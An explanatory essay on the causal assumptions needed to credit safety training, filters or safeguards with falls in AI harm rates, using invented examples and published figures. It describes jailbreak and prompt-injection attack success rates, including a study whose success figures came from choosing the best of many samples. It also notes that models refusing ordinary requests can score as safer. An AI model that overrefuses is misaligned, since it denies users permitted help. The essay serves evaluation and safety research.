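# Causal assumptions behind crediting safety interventions with falls in AI model harm

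## What it takes to say a mitigation caused a fall in harm

When companies release a new version of an AI model, they usually publish some measure of how much harm it does, such as how often it gives dangerous instructions or takes a destructive action while working on a user's computer. If the figure has fallen, the developer often credits a mitigation, meaning a step intended to reduce harm, such as extra safety training, a filter on the model's inputs or outputs, or a changed system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user types anything). Saying that the mitigation caused the fall is a stronger claim than saying that the new version does less harm, and it can be false even when every published number is right.

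*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a correlational claim as a statement of statistical association that implies nothing about what produced the outcome. It defines a causal claim as a statement that access to AI or use of it changed a specified outcome in a specified population, and it accepts only randomised designs as support for such a claim. Statisticians in general also accept causal conclusions from other data, provided that somebody states and defends the assumptions. A developer that compares last spring's model with this autumn's has not randomised anything, so it has to state and defend its assumptions to claim that a mitigation caused a fall in harm.

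### The missing harm rate

Suppose a developer finds that 12% of the answers from its deployed model, Release A, are harmful. It then ships Release B, which has had a new round of safety training, and finds that 5% of B's answers are harmful. A release is a model version as deployed, with its training, system prompt, filters and settings, so two releases can differ in many ways at once. The percentages are harm rates, meaning the share of a defined set of prompts, runs or conversations in which a defined harmful outcome occurs. The developer announces that the new training cut harmful answers by 7 percentage points.

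Whether that is true depends on what Release B would have scored without the new training. Statisticians write such quantities as potential outcomes. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace this notation to Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments and Rubin's 1974 extension of it to studies without randomisation. Y(1) is a unit's outcome with the treatment, and Y(0) is the same unit's outcome without it. Here Y_B(1) is the harm rate of Release B with the new training, and Y_B(0) is the harm rate B would have if the developer had left out the new training and changed nothing else. Y_A(0) is the harm rate of Release A, which never had the training.

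The developer's 7 points are Y_B(1) − Y_A(0). Subtract Y_B(0) from that and add it back, and the difference splits in two:

Y_B(1) − Y_A(0) = [Y_B(1) − Y_B(0)] + [Y_B(0) − Y_A(0)]

If, in this invented example, Release B would have scored 9% without the new training, then the change from Release A's 12% to Release B's 5% is (5 − 9) + (9 − 12) = −4 − 3 = −7 points. The first bracket is the effect of the training on Release B, and the second is the effect of everything else that changed between A and B. The training therefore accounts for 4 points of the fall, and the other 3 would have happened without it. The change can be split this way whatever the scores are, because the two brackets always add up to the total.

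The 9% is not in the developer's announcement, and comparing the two releases cannot establish it. Other values fit the published figures just as well. If B would have scored 12% without the training, the developer is exactly right. If it would have scored 5%, the training had no effect. At 4%, the training slightly increased harm, and other improvements hid the increase. At 15%, perhaps because B is more capable and answers dangerous questions more fully, the training removed 10 points of harm, which is more than the developer claimed. The training may therefore have reduced harm by more than the observed fall.

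Each of these rates is an average over many prompts, and the average can hide changes in both directions. A fall from 9% to 5% might mean that 4% of prompts went from a harmful answer to a harmless one, or that 6% improved and 2% got worse. Wang and colleagues distinguish the individual causal effect, which applies to a single unit, from the average causal effect, which applies to a population. Most studies aim to estimate the average because of what the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe Y(1) and Y(0) for the same unit. Russo, Wunsch and Mouchart (2018), in *Causality in the Social Sciences*, give the example of a person with a headache, who cannot both take an aspirin and not take it.

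Unlike a patient, a model can be copied. A developer could keep a version of B from before the safety training, or train B again without it, and give the same prompts to the versions with and without the training. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes the ideal experiment as training many models with the treatment and many without, then comparing average outcomes. That is expensive for a large model, but tests of measures that don't change the training cost less. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using tools) had caused harm, then reran whole sessions on the same model with one element changed. A note that gave the agent a fact about the hazard and its consequence lowered harm for every model tested, compared with a neutral note. Restating the rule in the user's message left harm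 at 67% to 80%. The sessions with the neutral note gave the researchers a measured stand-in for Y(0) when they compared the notes. The developer in the invented case has only Release A as a stand-in, which is a different model.

### More data will not supply it

People arguing over a result like this one often confuse identification with estimation. Identification concerns whether the kind of data available, together with stated assumptions, determines the causal effect uniquely. Estimation concerns how precisely the effect can be calculated from a finite amount of that data. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to building language models and rightly put identification first.

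Suppose the developer observes scores of 12% for Release A and 5% for Release B. The true effect of the training is 4 points if B would have scored 9% without it, and 7 points if B would have scored 12%. Both cases produce the same observed scores, so collecting more answers cannot distinguish them. The effect is not identified until the developer adds an assumption or a different kind of data.

A larger sample can make the evidence look stronger while making the conclusion about the training worse. Suppose the developer scores 200 answers from each release and finds 24 harmful ones from A and 10 from B. The usual 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 1.6 to 12.4 percentage points, which is wide but includes the training's true effect of 4 points. If the developer scores 20,000 answers from each release and finds the same percentages, the interval narrows to about 6.5 to 7.5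 points and excludes the true effect. The interval is still valid for the difference between the two releases, but it is a poor estimate of the training's effect.

Frauen and colleagues give an example in which the scoring is at fault. Suppose a language model judges whether answers are good or bad, but systematically gives long answers higher scores than they deserve, and there are no unbiased human labels to check it against. Then the effect of a design change on what users really get cannot be identified from the model's scores. Scoring more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

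It is easiest to see what an assumption can do in a version of the invented case where the assumption is true. In this version, both harm rates come from live conversations, and only the training and the mix of conversations changed between releases. Risky topics make up 40% of Release A's conversations and 20% of Release B's. Release A gives harmful answers in 21% of risky conversations and 6% of the others, which averages to 12%. Release B gives them in 9% and 4%, which averages to 5%. Without the training, Release B would have answered each kind of conversation as Release A did, so the missing figure, its harm rate without the training, is 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 6, or 9%.

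The general formula, in Wang and colleagues' account, compares like with like and then averages. With T for the treatment, Y for the outcome and L for the background variables that somebody has measured, it reads:

average causal effect = average over L of [E(Y | T = 1, L) − E(Y | T = 0, L)]

E stands for the expected value, here a harm rate. Averaging over Release B's own conversations, as above, gives the effect on the cases that received the treatment, while the average causal effect is taken over the whole population. Frauen and colleagues describe the same structure in a system that routes users' queries to different models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, comparing average results makes that model look worse than it is.

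The formula is valid only if, among conversations of the same kind, the training is the only difference between the two releases that affects harm. If Release B also had a new output filter, the formula would still give 9%, but that answer would be wrong, and nothing in the calculation would show the developer the error.

### Russo's three layers of assumptions

In *Causal Arrows in Econometric Models* (2009), the philosopher Federica Russo asks what justifies an economist in interpreting a statistical model causally. Her answer sorts the assumptions by the kind of support each needs, which makes it a useful checklist for the developer too.

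She starts with associational models, which only describe how one variable varies with others. These models rest on statistical assumptions. Her examples are that relations are linear, distributions are normal, variables are measured without error, and the errors in the equation are uncorrelated with the explanatory variables. Comparing two percentages requires sound measurement, though not linearity. If the judge that scored Release A was stricter than the judge that scored Release B, even the descriptive claim fails.

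A causal model keeps the statistical assumptions and adds what Russo calls extra-statistical assumptions. These have causal meaning, or at least do not concern the statistical properties of the distributions, and statistical tests cannot check them. They include time order, the direction of the causal relation, and the causal mechanism. The association between the new training and low harm is symmetric, so it does not show the direction of causation. We need evidence beyond the two harm rates to know that the training came first and that it could change how the model answers.

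Russo's remaining layer consists of causal assumptions, and two of them matter most. Covariate sufficiency means that the model's explanatory variables are all the variables needed to explain the variation in the outcome. No confounding means that the researcher has ruled out other factors that could account for the apparent relation. Russo cites a ranking by Stone in which covariate sufficiency is the strongest assumption of this family. She holds that causal assumptions, unlike extra-statistical ones, can be tested statistically, though many statisticians would disagree when it comes to unmeasured confounders.

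The boundaries between the layers are not sharp. Russo (2009) treats invariance, the stability of a relation across different settings, as something to test for, while Russo (2010), in *Are Causal Analysis and System Analysis Compatible Approaches?*, lists it among the causal assumptions. This difference matters little to the scheme, whose main lesson is that stricter statistical tests do not by themselves justify a causal interpretation. The developer with 40,000 scored answers has done a lot of work on the statistical layer but none on the other two.

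Both causal assumptions rest on what Russo calls the closure of the system, which means that outside influences do not disturb the variables under study, so an analyst can separate them from the larger network of variables around them. Her 2010 article distinguishes two versions. Strong closure allows no outside influence on any variable, and she considers it too strong for normal use. Weak closure allows outside influences as long as they are uncorrelated with one another. If they are correlated, closure fails, and the resulting confounding prevents the researcher from estimating the relation between the variables correctly.

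In the invented case, many outside influences are harmless under weak closure. Randomness in training may change B's harm rate slightly, but it adds noise rather than bias if it is unrelated to the decision to add safety training. But suppose a scandal over Release A led the developer both to add the training and to tighten its filters. The scandal would then affect the harm rate through the filters as well as the training, and both changes would arrive together. Having only two releases makes the problem worse, because every difference between A and B is perfectly correlated with the presence of the training, whether or not the two have a common cause.

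Russo argues that researchers would learn about the scandal or the filters from background knowledge, which in economics includes theory, earlier studies and familiarity with how an institution works. For a model release, it would include the record of what changed in training and deployment. In her account, researchers use this knowledge to form a causal hypothesis, then build a statistical model and check whether the data match what they would expect if the hypothesis were true. Her standard example is the correlation between storks and births in Alsace, which nobody thinks is causal because nothing else we know makes it plausible. Safety training, by contrast, is such a plausible cause of lower harm that checking for plausibility would rule out almost no claim that it caused a fall.

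Russo recounts a dispute in which background knowledge mattered more. Adams and colleagues studied Americans aged 70 and over and found that wealth was more strongly associated with mental and chronic illness than with sudden illness. They suggested that gaps in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, caused the pattern. Adda and colleagues then applied the same method to British and Swedish data and got very similar results. The original statistics still held, but Medicare could hardly explain the pattern when it also appeared in countries with quite different medical systems.

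Background knowledge can also assume the conclusion it is meant to support. Moneta and Russo acknowledge this risk of circularity in *Causal models and evidential pluralism in econometrics*, and they address it by excluding any specific assumption about the relation under study. Under this rule, a developer may use the fact that the new training covered requests about weapons and left out requests about fraud, but not the belief that safety training lowers harm, since that belief is in dispute.

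### How the terms line up with the standard list

Most recent work on causal inference uses a different list: consistency, exchangeability and positivity. The correspondence with Russo's terms is only partial.

| Standard assumption | What it requires in the invented case | Nearest term in Russo | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The measured 5% equals Y_B(1) for one well-defined kind of safety training | Invariance | Invariance concerns a relation that stays stable across settings, and a vague treatment could still pass |
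| Exchangeability | Without the training, both releases would have had the same harm rate, if need be after adjustment for measured variables | No confounding, with weak closure | Close, but closure covers the whole model and exchangeability only one treatment and one outcome |
| Positivity | For every relevant combination of the other variables, cases with and without the training can occur | None | Russo's method depends on variation in the cause, but she does not list this as an assumption |

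Invariance is in the first row because it plays the same role as consistency. Wang and colleagues point out that potential-outcome methods use consistency to connect what people observe with what would happen under an intervention, and that structural equation models use invariance to do this. Consistency also requires a well-defined treatment. The Oxford lecture notes *Causal assumptions* illustrate this with body weight. A drug and an exercise regime may take off the same number of kilos but leave different risks of a heart attack, so "losing weight" does not name a single treatment, and "safety training" may not either. The notes add the assumption of no interference, which means that treating one unit does not affect the outcomes of the others.

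The table has no row for covariate sufficiency because it is a stronger requirement than anything on the standard list. Exchangeability requires only enough measured variables to break the non-causal link between the training and the harm rate, not all the variables that explain why harm varies. The two are easy to confuse because the Oxford notes give "causal sufficiency" as another name for exchangeability. Russo's later work with Wunsch and Mouchart is closer to the stronger requirement, since it proposes conditioning on all the other direct causes of the outcome to deal with confounders.

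The table also has no row for time order or mechanism. The notation Y(1) and Y(0) already treats the training as the cause and the harm rate as the effect, before any data are collected. The formula for the average causal effect is the same whether or not anyone can explain how the training changes the model's answers.

If the developer compares the two releases without any adjustment, exchangeability requires Y_B(0) to equal Y_A(0), which makes the second bracket of the decomposition zero. In the invented case the two values are 9% and 12%, so exchangeability fails. The developer might try to adjust for the release itself to account for the many other differences between A and B. But every copy of B had the training and no copy of A did, so positivity fails, and neither release has both trained and untrained copies to compare. Besides the two published harm rates, the developer therefore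 needs either a version of B without the training or enough knowledge of what else changed to work out what that version's harm rate would have been.

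## Stating the causal claim exactly

A developer that says "our safety work reduced harm" has left out most of what anyone would need to check the claim: which work it means, what it would have shipped otherwise, which harms it counted, in whose conversations, and over what period. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study aims to estimate its estimand. Writing down the estimand settles these details before anyone argues about the evidence.

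Drug regulators have long experience in stating causal claims exactly. The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) defines an estimand, the treatment effect to be estimated, by specifying the treatment and its alternative, the patients, the variable to measure in each patient, and the summary that turns the measurements into one comparison. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) also counts "intercurrent events" as a component. These are events after the start of treatment that change what the measurements mean, such as a patient taking a second drug.

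A causal claim about a mitigation in an AI model can be stated in five parts: the mitigation, the alternative it is compared with, the outcome, the population of prompts or users, and the period. The list includes the alternative separately because it is easy to leave out, and the period because both models and the people who attack them change from month to month.

### The five parts at work

The invented developer of Releases A and B might define the effect it is claiming as the change in the share of answers that contain usable instructions for a serious crime, compared with shipping Release B without the new safety training. The claim would cover requests from users of the public chat product in the first three months after launch. The developer should also say whether the change is absolute or relative, since a fall from 12% to 5% is a drop of 7 percentage points but a relative reduction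 of 58%, which sounds larger.

A claim that harm would have been higher without a safety intervention needs to specify what "without" means. Didelez, in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology*, points out that doctors never leave some very ill patients untreated, so a comparison with no treatment is not practical or relevant for them. Similarly, a developer is unlikely to release a model with no safety training. The comparison that matters for its decisions may be between the new safety training and last year's, and that effect could be much smaller than the effect compared with no safety training.

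*Using the target trial framework for combining information* (2026) warns that researchers who leave the population implicit can miss serious flaws in everything else. Figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, show how much a safeguard's effect can depend on the population, in this case the setting where the model is attacked. VentureBeat reported that in a constrained coding environment, the attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts with no safeguards in place. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the figure reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards therefore lowered the success rate by 21.5 percentage points in the graphical setting, but could not have lowered it in the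 coding environment, where it was already zero.

Smaller differences in the mix of prompts matter too. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts the clinical framework to machine learning and shows that the composition of a language-model benchmark along unmeasured dimensions can affect how models perform relative to one another.

Setting the period raises the question of how to handle intercurrent events. Suppose the developer adds an emergency output filter three weeks after launching Release B. Under what the FDA guidance calls a treatment-policy strategy, the developer counts all harm over the three months, whether or not the filter was running. Under a hypothetical strategy, the developer estimates what the harm rate would have been without the filter. The hypothetical figure is closer to what someone crediting the training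 wants, but it is harder to get and requires more assumptions.

The FDA guidance also sets an order of work, in which the objective comes first, then the estimand, then the method. The available data should not determine the estimand. AI evaluation often reverses this order, with developers computing a score and then looking for a claim to fit it. Binette and Reiter complain that evaluation too often stops at computing benchmark scores, without directly considering how performance would generalise beyond the benchmark.

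### One fall in harm, three claims

The hypothetical fall from 12% to 5% can support at least three claims. Each has its own alternative and needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Alternative | Harm rate, alternative to actual (invented) | Effect | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing Release A with Release B reduced harm | Keeping Release A | 12% to 5% | −7 points | Both releases on the same prompts with the same scoring, or random assignment of users to A or B |
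| The new safety training reduced harm | Release B without the training | 9% to 5% | −4 points | A version of B that skipped the training, or a defensible estimate of its harm rate |
| The weapons dataset in that training reduced harm | Release B with the rest of the training | 6% to 5% | −1 point | A version of B that had all the training except this dataset |

The claim about the whole release treats everything that changed as one package, so it can be made without identifying the individual changes. That suits a customer deciding whether to upgrade, but it is of little use to an engineer deciding what to keep for the next model.

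The dataset's effect also depends on what other data it is combined with. Suppose training on the weapons dataset alone would take Release B from 9% to 7%. The dataset then produces a 2-point drop by itself but only a 1-point drop when added to the other data, perhaps because the other data teach some of the same refusals. Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects.

According to the FDA guidance, a design that suits one estimand might not suit another. Even a flawless test of Release A against Release B supports only the claim about the whole release.

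### "Safety training" is not one thing

The consistency assumption lets the developer read the measured 5% as Y_B(1). It fails if "safety training" covers several different things. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* warns that the researcher is then comparing different treatments under the same label.

Suppose the developer could have trained Release B mainly on examples of refusals, which would give a harm rate of 5%, or mainly on examples of partial but safe answers, which would give 8%. Both count as safety training, so Y_B(1) has two possible values. Compared with the 9% harm rate without training, the effect is either −4 or −1 percentage points. "The effect of safety training" therefore has no single value until the developer specifies the version. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, observe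 that researchers generally assume, explicitly or implicitly, that this problem does not arise.

The effect of "safeguards" can differ widely between versions. In a post on prompt-injection defences for its browser extension, Anthropic reported attack success rates for several models with no added safeguards, with its old safeguards and with improved ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%, so the old safeguards lowered the rate by 0.4 percentage points and the improved ones by 6.6. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 13.8%, 10.7% and 2.0%.

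The claim also needs to name the alternative, because the safeguards' share of the fall in the same figures depends on whether they or the model change first. The rate falls 9.3 points, from 10.7% for Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the improved ones. The safeguards account for 8.7 points and the model for 0.6 if the safeguards change first, but for 6.2 and 3.1 if the model does. Anthropic's own attacker adapted as it went, so the configurations shared an attack procedure but may not have faced identical attacks.

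Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, treats consistency as a condition for reading a number as a causal effect, and the question in his title cannot be answered until someone specifies which water and how much. A developer need not list every detail of an intervention, however, because according to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, versions may differ as long as the differences do not meaningfully change the effect. The claim must state which topics the training examples covered, but it can probably leave out the order in which the model saw those examples.

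Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), a blog in the tradition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, calls consistency a theorem of counterfactual logic rather than an assumption. On this view, a counterfactual such as "had this person weighed less" is well defined, and it only looks inconsistent when people confuse the lower weight with the diet or drug that causes it. The side effects of the diet or drug matter for estimation but don't change the counterfactual's definition. This dispute matters for claims about a model's state, such as "greater caution reduced harm". Safety training is an action with its own side effects, so on either view the developer has to describe what it did.

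Naming the version also limits how widely the result applies. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* notes that the consistency assumption affects whether an effect applies in new settings, in ways that can be hard to predict. The next model will get different data under the same intervention name. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises readers to treat a single study as informative about one configuration.

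### When one user's filter changes another user's outcome

A mitigation can also violate the no-interference assumption by changing outcomes for users who never received it. NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* gives the example of a flu vaccine trial in which participants mix with other people and the protection extends to them.

Suppose a developer turns on a new filter for a random half of its accounts, and some of the people it blocks continue from second accounts that lack the filter. In this invented case, the harm rate is 6% in the filtered half and rises from 10% to 14% in the unfiltered half. Comparing the two halves suggests that the filter lowers harm by 8 percentage points. If filtering every account would also produce a rate of 6%, a full rollout would lower harm by only 4 points, from 10% to 6%. Random assignment does not prevent this error, because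 people switch accounts after the assignment. Assigning larger groups might prevent it. NHS England mentions moving from individuals to whole cities or countries, and a developer could likewise filter all the accounts in some countries and none in others, provided that few people switch between them.

### Attack success rates as estimates

Many published harm figures are attack success rates, the share of attacks that get a model to misbehave. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of these rates often do not support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer. They treat each observed rate as an estimate of a population quantity, the attack success probability. To define it, researchers must specify what counts as success, the distribution of harmful goals that attackers pursue, the conditions of attack (such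 as the attacker's resources), and how to combine several attempts at the same goal.

A comparison is meaningful if the population quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the observed rates measure those quantities properly (measurement validity).

Chouldechova and colleagues explain coherence with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on standard care. The two rates are comparable because both measure three-year survival, though whether the treatment is better overall also depends on side effects and perhaps on cost. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care, the comparison would be invalid no matter how many patients they had enrolled.

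They think AI researchers often make this mistake. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues of two jailbreaks (methods for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for an established rival. They generated one response to each harmful prompt with the rival method. For their own method, they generated 392 responses to each prompt, 8 at each of 49 sampling settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one to be judged. If each response to a prompt had only a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would produce at least one success about 98% of the time.

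Chouldechova and colleagues then separated the effect of the sampling settings from the effect of the number of tries. They drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 prompts under each setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% across the settings, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's output is). The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperature made many prompts less likely to succeed on a given try, but it also moved more prompts from almost no chance to a small one, and a small chance on each try becomes a larger chance of at least one success over 49 tries. The result was less clear on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where the single-response success rate also rose with temperature.

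They also tested Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, sampling 50 responses at a high temperature for each of 160 plain prompts from another study. The model gave at least one successful response to 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they make it doubtful that the jailbreak's cleverness explains most of its score.

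Measurement validity can fail even when the definitions match. Judges make errors, and may make more of them on one model's answers than on another's. The prompts may also be poor examples of what they are meant to represent. For example, 10 of those 160 prompts were about political activities, and each was meant to elicit a violation of a provider's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the 10 against OpenAI's policy and found that complying with one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline, and two were plainly fine.

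### Attempt limits

The arithmetic of repeated attempts is simple enough to do by hand. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Suppose a developer tests one release with a single attempt per prompt and reports 2%, then tests an identical release with 20 attempts per prompt and reports 33%. The increase comes entirely from the extra attempts. Even if the later release had been twice as resistant, with a 1% chance per attempt, its reported rate would have been about 18%, nine times that of the first release.

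The same is true of real figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results for Claude Opus 4.8 and its successor Opus 5. The attack success rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2% on one attempt and from 5.5% to 2.0% within 15 attempts. Comparing the old model's single-attempt rate with the new model's 15-attempt rate would wrongly suggest that attacks had become four times as successful. Even when the attempt limits match, the improvement is 0.3 percentage points for one attempt and 3.5 for 15, so a claim about its size has to include the number of attempts.

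The average success rate per attempt is not enough to convert a rate from one attempt limit to another with the formula. Suppose a tenth of prompts succeed 20% of the time and the rest never do. The average is still 2% per attempt, but only about 10% of prompts succeed within 20 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates from the security firm Gray Swan of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would be about 38% and 99%. The reported rates are lower, so either some targets are much harder than others or an attack that has failed once tends to fail again.

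The right limit on attempts depends on the population in the estimand. A system that bans an account after three suspicious requests needs a different limit from one that an attacker can query for hours. Developers do not use a common limit. In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents, Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.8 at several attempt counts between 1 and 200, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on an internal test of known attacks. Readers cannot correct for this mismatch unless the developers kept detailed records of individual attempts.

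### Harm rates, total harm and harm to people

A harm rate is the share of answers that are harmful, so it can fall while the number of harmful answers rises. Suppose Release A gives a million answers a month, of which 12% are harmful, and Release B gives three million, of which 5% are harmful. Harmful answers rise from 120,000 to 150,000 a month. But if Release B would have had a 9% harm rate without the training, at the same level of use, it would have given 270,000 harmful answers a month, so the training prevented 120,000. In that case, "the training prevented harm" and "the product now does more harm than before" are both true, and a developer should make clear which it is claiming. Neither count accounts for severity, which would need a separate outcome measure.

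Counting harmful answers also measures harm to people only indirectly. A dangerous answer hurts somebody only if a person acts on it and the instructions work, and a refusal may only send that person to another product. Binette and Reiter warn that benchmark performance can correlate poorly with performance in real applications. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly distinguishes benchmarks, which assess a model's outputs on fixed test sets, from trials that randomise people and measure what they do. A developer that has only tested prompts can make a causal claim about the model's outputs, but would need evidence about injuries, fraud or attacks to make a claim about those outcomes.

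### Refusals need a second outcome

A model that refused every request would have a harm rate of zero. Less extreme refusal can lower the rate too, so the harm rate alone cannot show whether a model has better judgement or is just more cautious about all requests. Suppose two versions of the safety training each lower Release B's harm rate from 9% to 5%, which makes them equally good by that measure. One leaves the share of legitimate requests that the model wrongly refuses at 2%, while the other raises it to 14%.

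Badly chosen test prompts make this worse. One of the "harmful" prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that refuses ordinary questions like this can get a better safety score even when its refusals prevent nothing dangerous.

The remedy is to report the harm rate together with the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses, for the same mitigation, alternative and period. Refused prompts should stay in the harm rate's denominator, because dropping them introduces another bias. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), for Claude Opus 4.1, reports separate evaluations for requests that violate its policies and for benign ones. Similarly, the FDA guidance suggests that a trial of a treatment's effect on symptoms might also compare how many patients in each group needed additional medication.

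The two outcomes should stay separate. Combining them into one score requires deciding how many refused questions about medication or chemistry homework are as bad as one harmful answer, which testing cannot settle.

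## Statistical assumptions: sampling and scoring

A fall in measured harm from 12% to 5% needs a causal explanation only if harm really fell. The difference could also come from chance in which prompts and answers the developer tested, or from mistakes by the judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer is harmful. These problems belong to the statistical layer of Russo's scheme, and a developer can check for most of them if it collects the right data.

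Official guidance on these assumptions is recent and covers harm only in part. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of voluntary practices, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until 31 March. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, added its own advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That document deals mainly with tests of capability and leaves out adversarial testing and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, the two sources of most published harm rates. Much of the advice still applies to measuring harm, but rare outcomes and judges' blind spots matter more there.

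### What the prompts stand for

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has wider confidence intervals because they account for the chance that a different sample of questions would have given a different result. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

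The same distinction applies to harm rates, and it matters most when a developer runs each prompt many times. Suppose a developer runs 50 prompts 20 times each. Five prompts produce a harmful answer every time and the other 45 never do, so 100 of the 1,000 answers are harmful. Treating the answers as 1,000 independent observations gives a harm rate of 10%, plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. But the developer has sampled only 50 prompts, so the estimate for similar requests in general is 10%, plus or minus 8.3 points. For those 50 prompts alone, the developer knows the rate almost exactly.

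Indeed (2026), the job-search company, describes such data as clustered, with N independent inputs and k correlated runs of each. It recommends the bootstrap for the confidence interval. To apply it here, the developer draws 50 prompts at random from its 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all 20 runs of each prompt drawn. The developer then computes the harm rate, repeats the process a few thousand times, and uses the range that holds the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

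Prompts can be related to one another as well. If 200 prompts consist of 40 families, each a single request worded five ways, answers within a family will tend to be similar. The variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within families. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 200 prompts carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. The developer should then resample whole families.

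Repeated runs are still useful because they show where the variation comes from. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which the tested models averaged roughly 83%. On one set, the models were more consistent when repeating a question, but their results varied more between questions. Similarly, a 5% harm rate may come from a few topics that the safety training missed or from a small risk on every prompt. NIST separates the two sources of variation with a generalised linear mixed model, a regression that estimates how difficult each question is. This can give narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

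### Comparing releases on the same prompts

Some prompts are more dangerous than others for almost any model, and a developer can remove much of that variation by giving both releases the same ones. For each prompt i, it takes the difference between the two results, dᵢ = yᵢ(B) − yᵢ(A), where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The estimated change is the average of these differences, and its standard error is:

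SE = s_d / √n

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of independent prompts. If each prompt is run several times, y becomes that prompt's harm rate.

Suppose that, in the invented example, the 24 harmful answers from Release A and 10 from Release B came from the same 200 prompts. Eight prompts produced harm from both releases, 16 from A only and 2 from B only. Accounting for the pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.8 to 2.1 percentage points and narrows the 95% interval for the fall from 1.6–12.4 points to 3.0–11.0. Without pairing, the developer would have needed about 360 prompts per release to get the same precision. Pairing also identifies the two prompts on which B did worse, which someone should read before attributing them to noise.

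### Variation between training runs

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the training data, so two models trained by the same recipe can have different harm rates. Error bars computed over prompts do not include this variation, because every answer from Release B came from the same trained model.

If harm rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure), the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, even if the recipes are equally safe. With 20,000 answers from each release, the interval for the fall from 12% to 5% was 6.5 to 7.5 points. Including the variation between runs would widen it to about 2.8 to 11.2 points, and adding prompts would hardly narrow it.

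Whether to include this variation depends on the claim. A customer choosing between A and B will get these two trained models, so the narrow interval is the right one. Someone who credits the safety training is making a claim about the training method, so the interval should include chance differences between training runs. Training each version three times would cut the 2.1 points to 1.2 and let the developer measure the variation instead of guessing it. If that is too expensive, the developer can repeat only the safety training from the same starting model, though this captures only the variation that arises at that stage.

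Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that standard confidence intervals also ignore variation from the prompt wording, the model's temperature and the choice of judge. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true value less than 95% of the time, and this shortfall grows with more data. Messing finds the omitted variation large enough to reverse conclusions. Repeating the comparison with a few other wordings and judges is an easy way to check whether a measured fall in harm still appears.

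### When no harmful runs turn up

Serious harms are often so rare that a test finds none. The usual formula for a confidence interval breaks down here, because with no harmful runs it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval still works. It contains every true rate that the data do not reject at the 5% level, and with no harmful outcomes in n independent runs its upper limit is:

upper limit = z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

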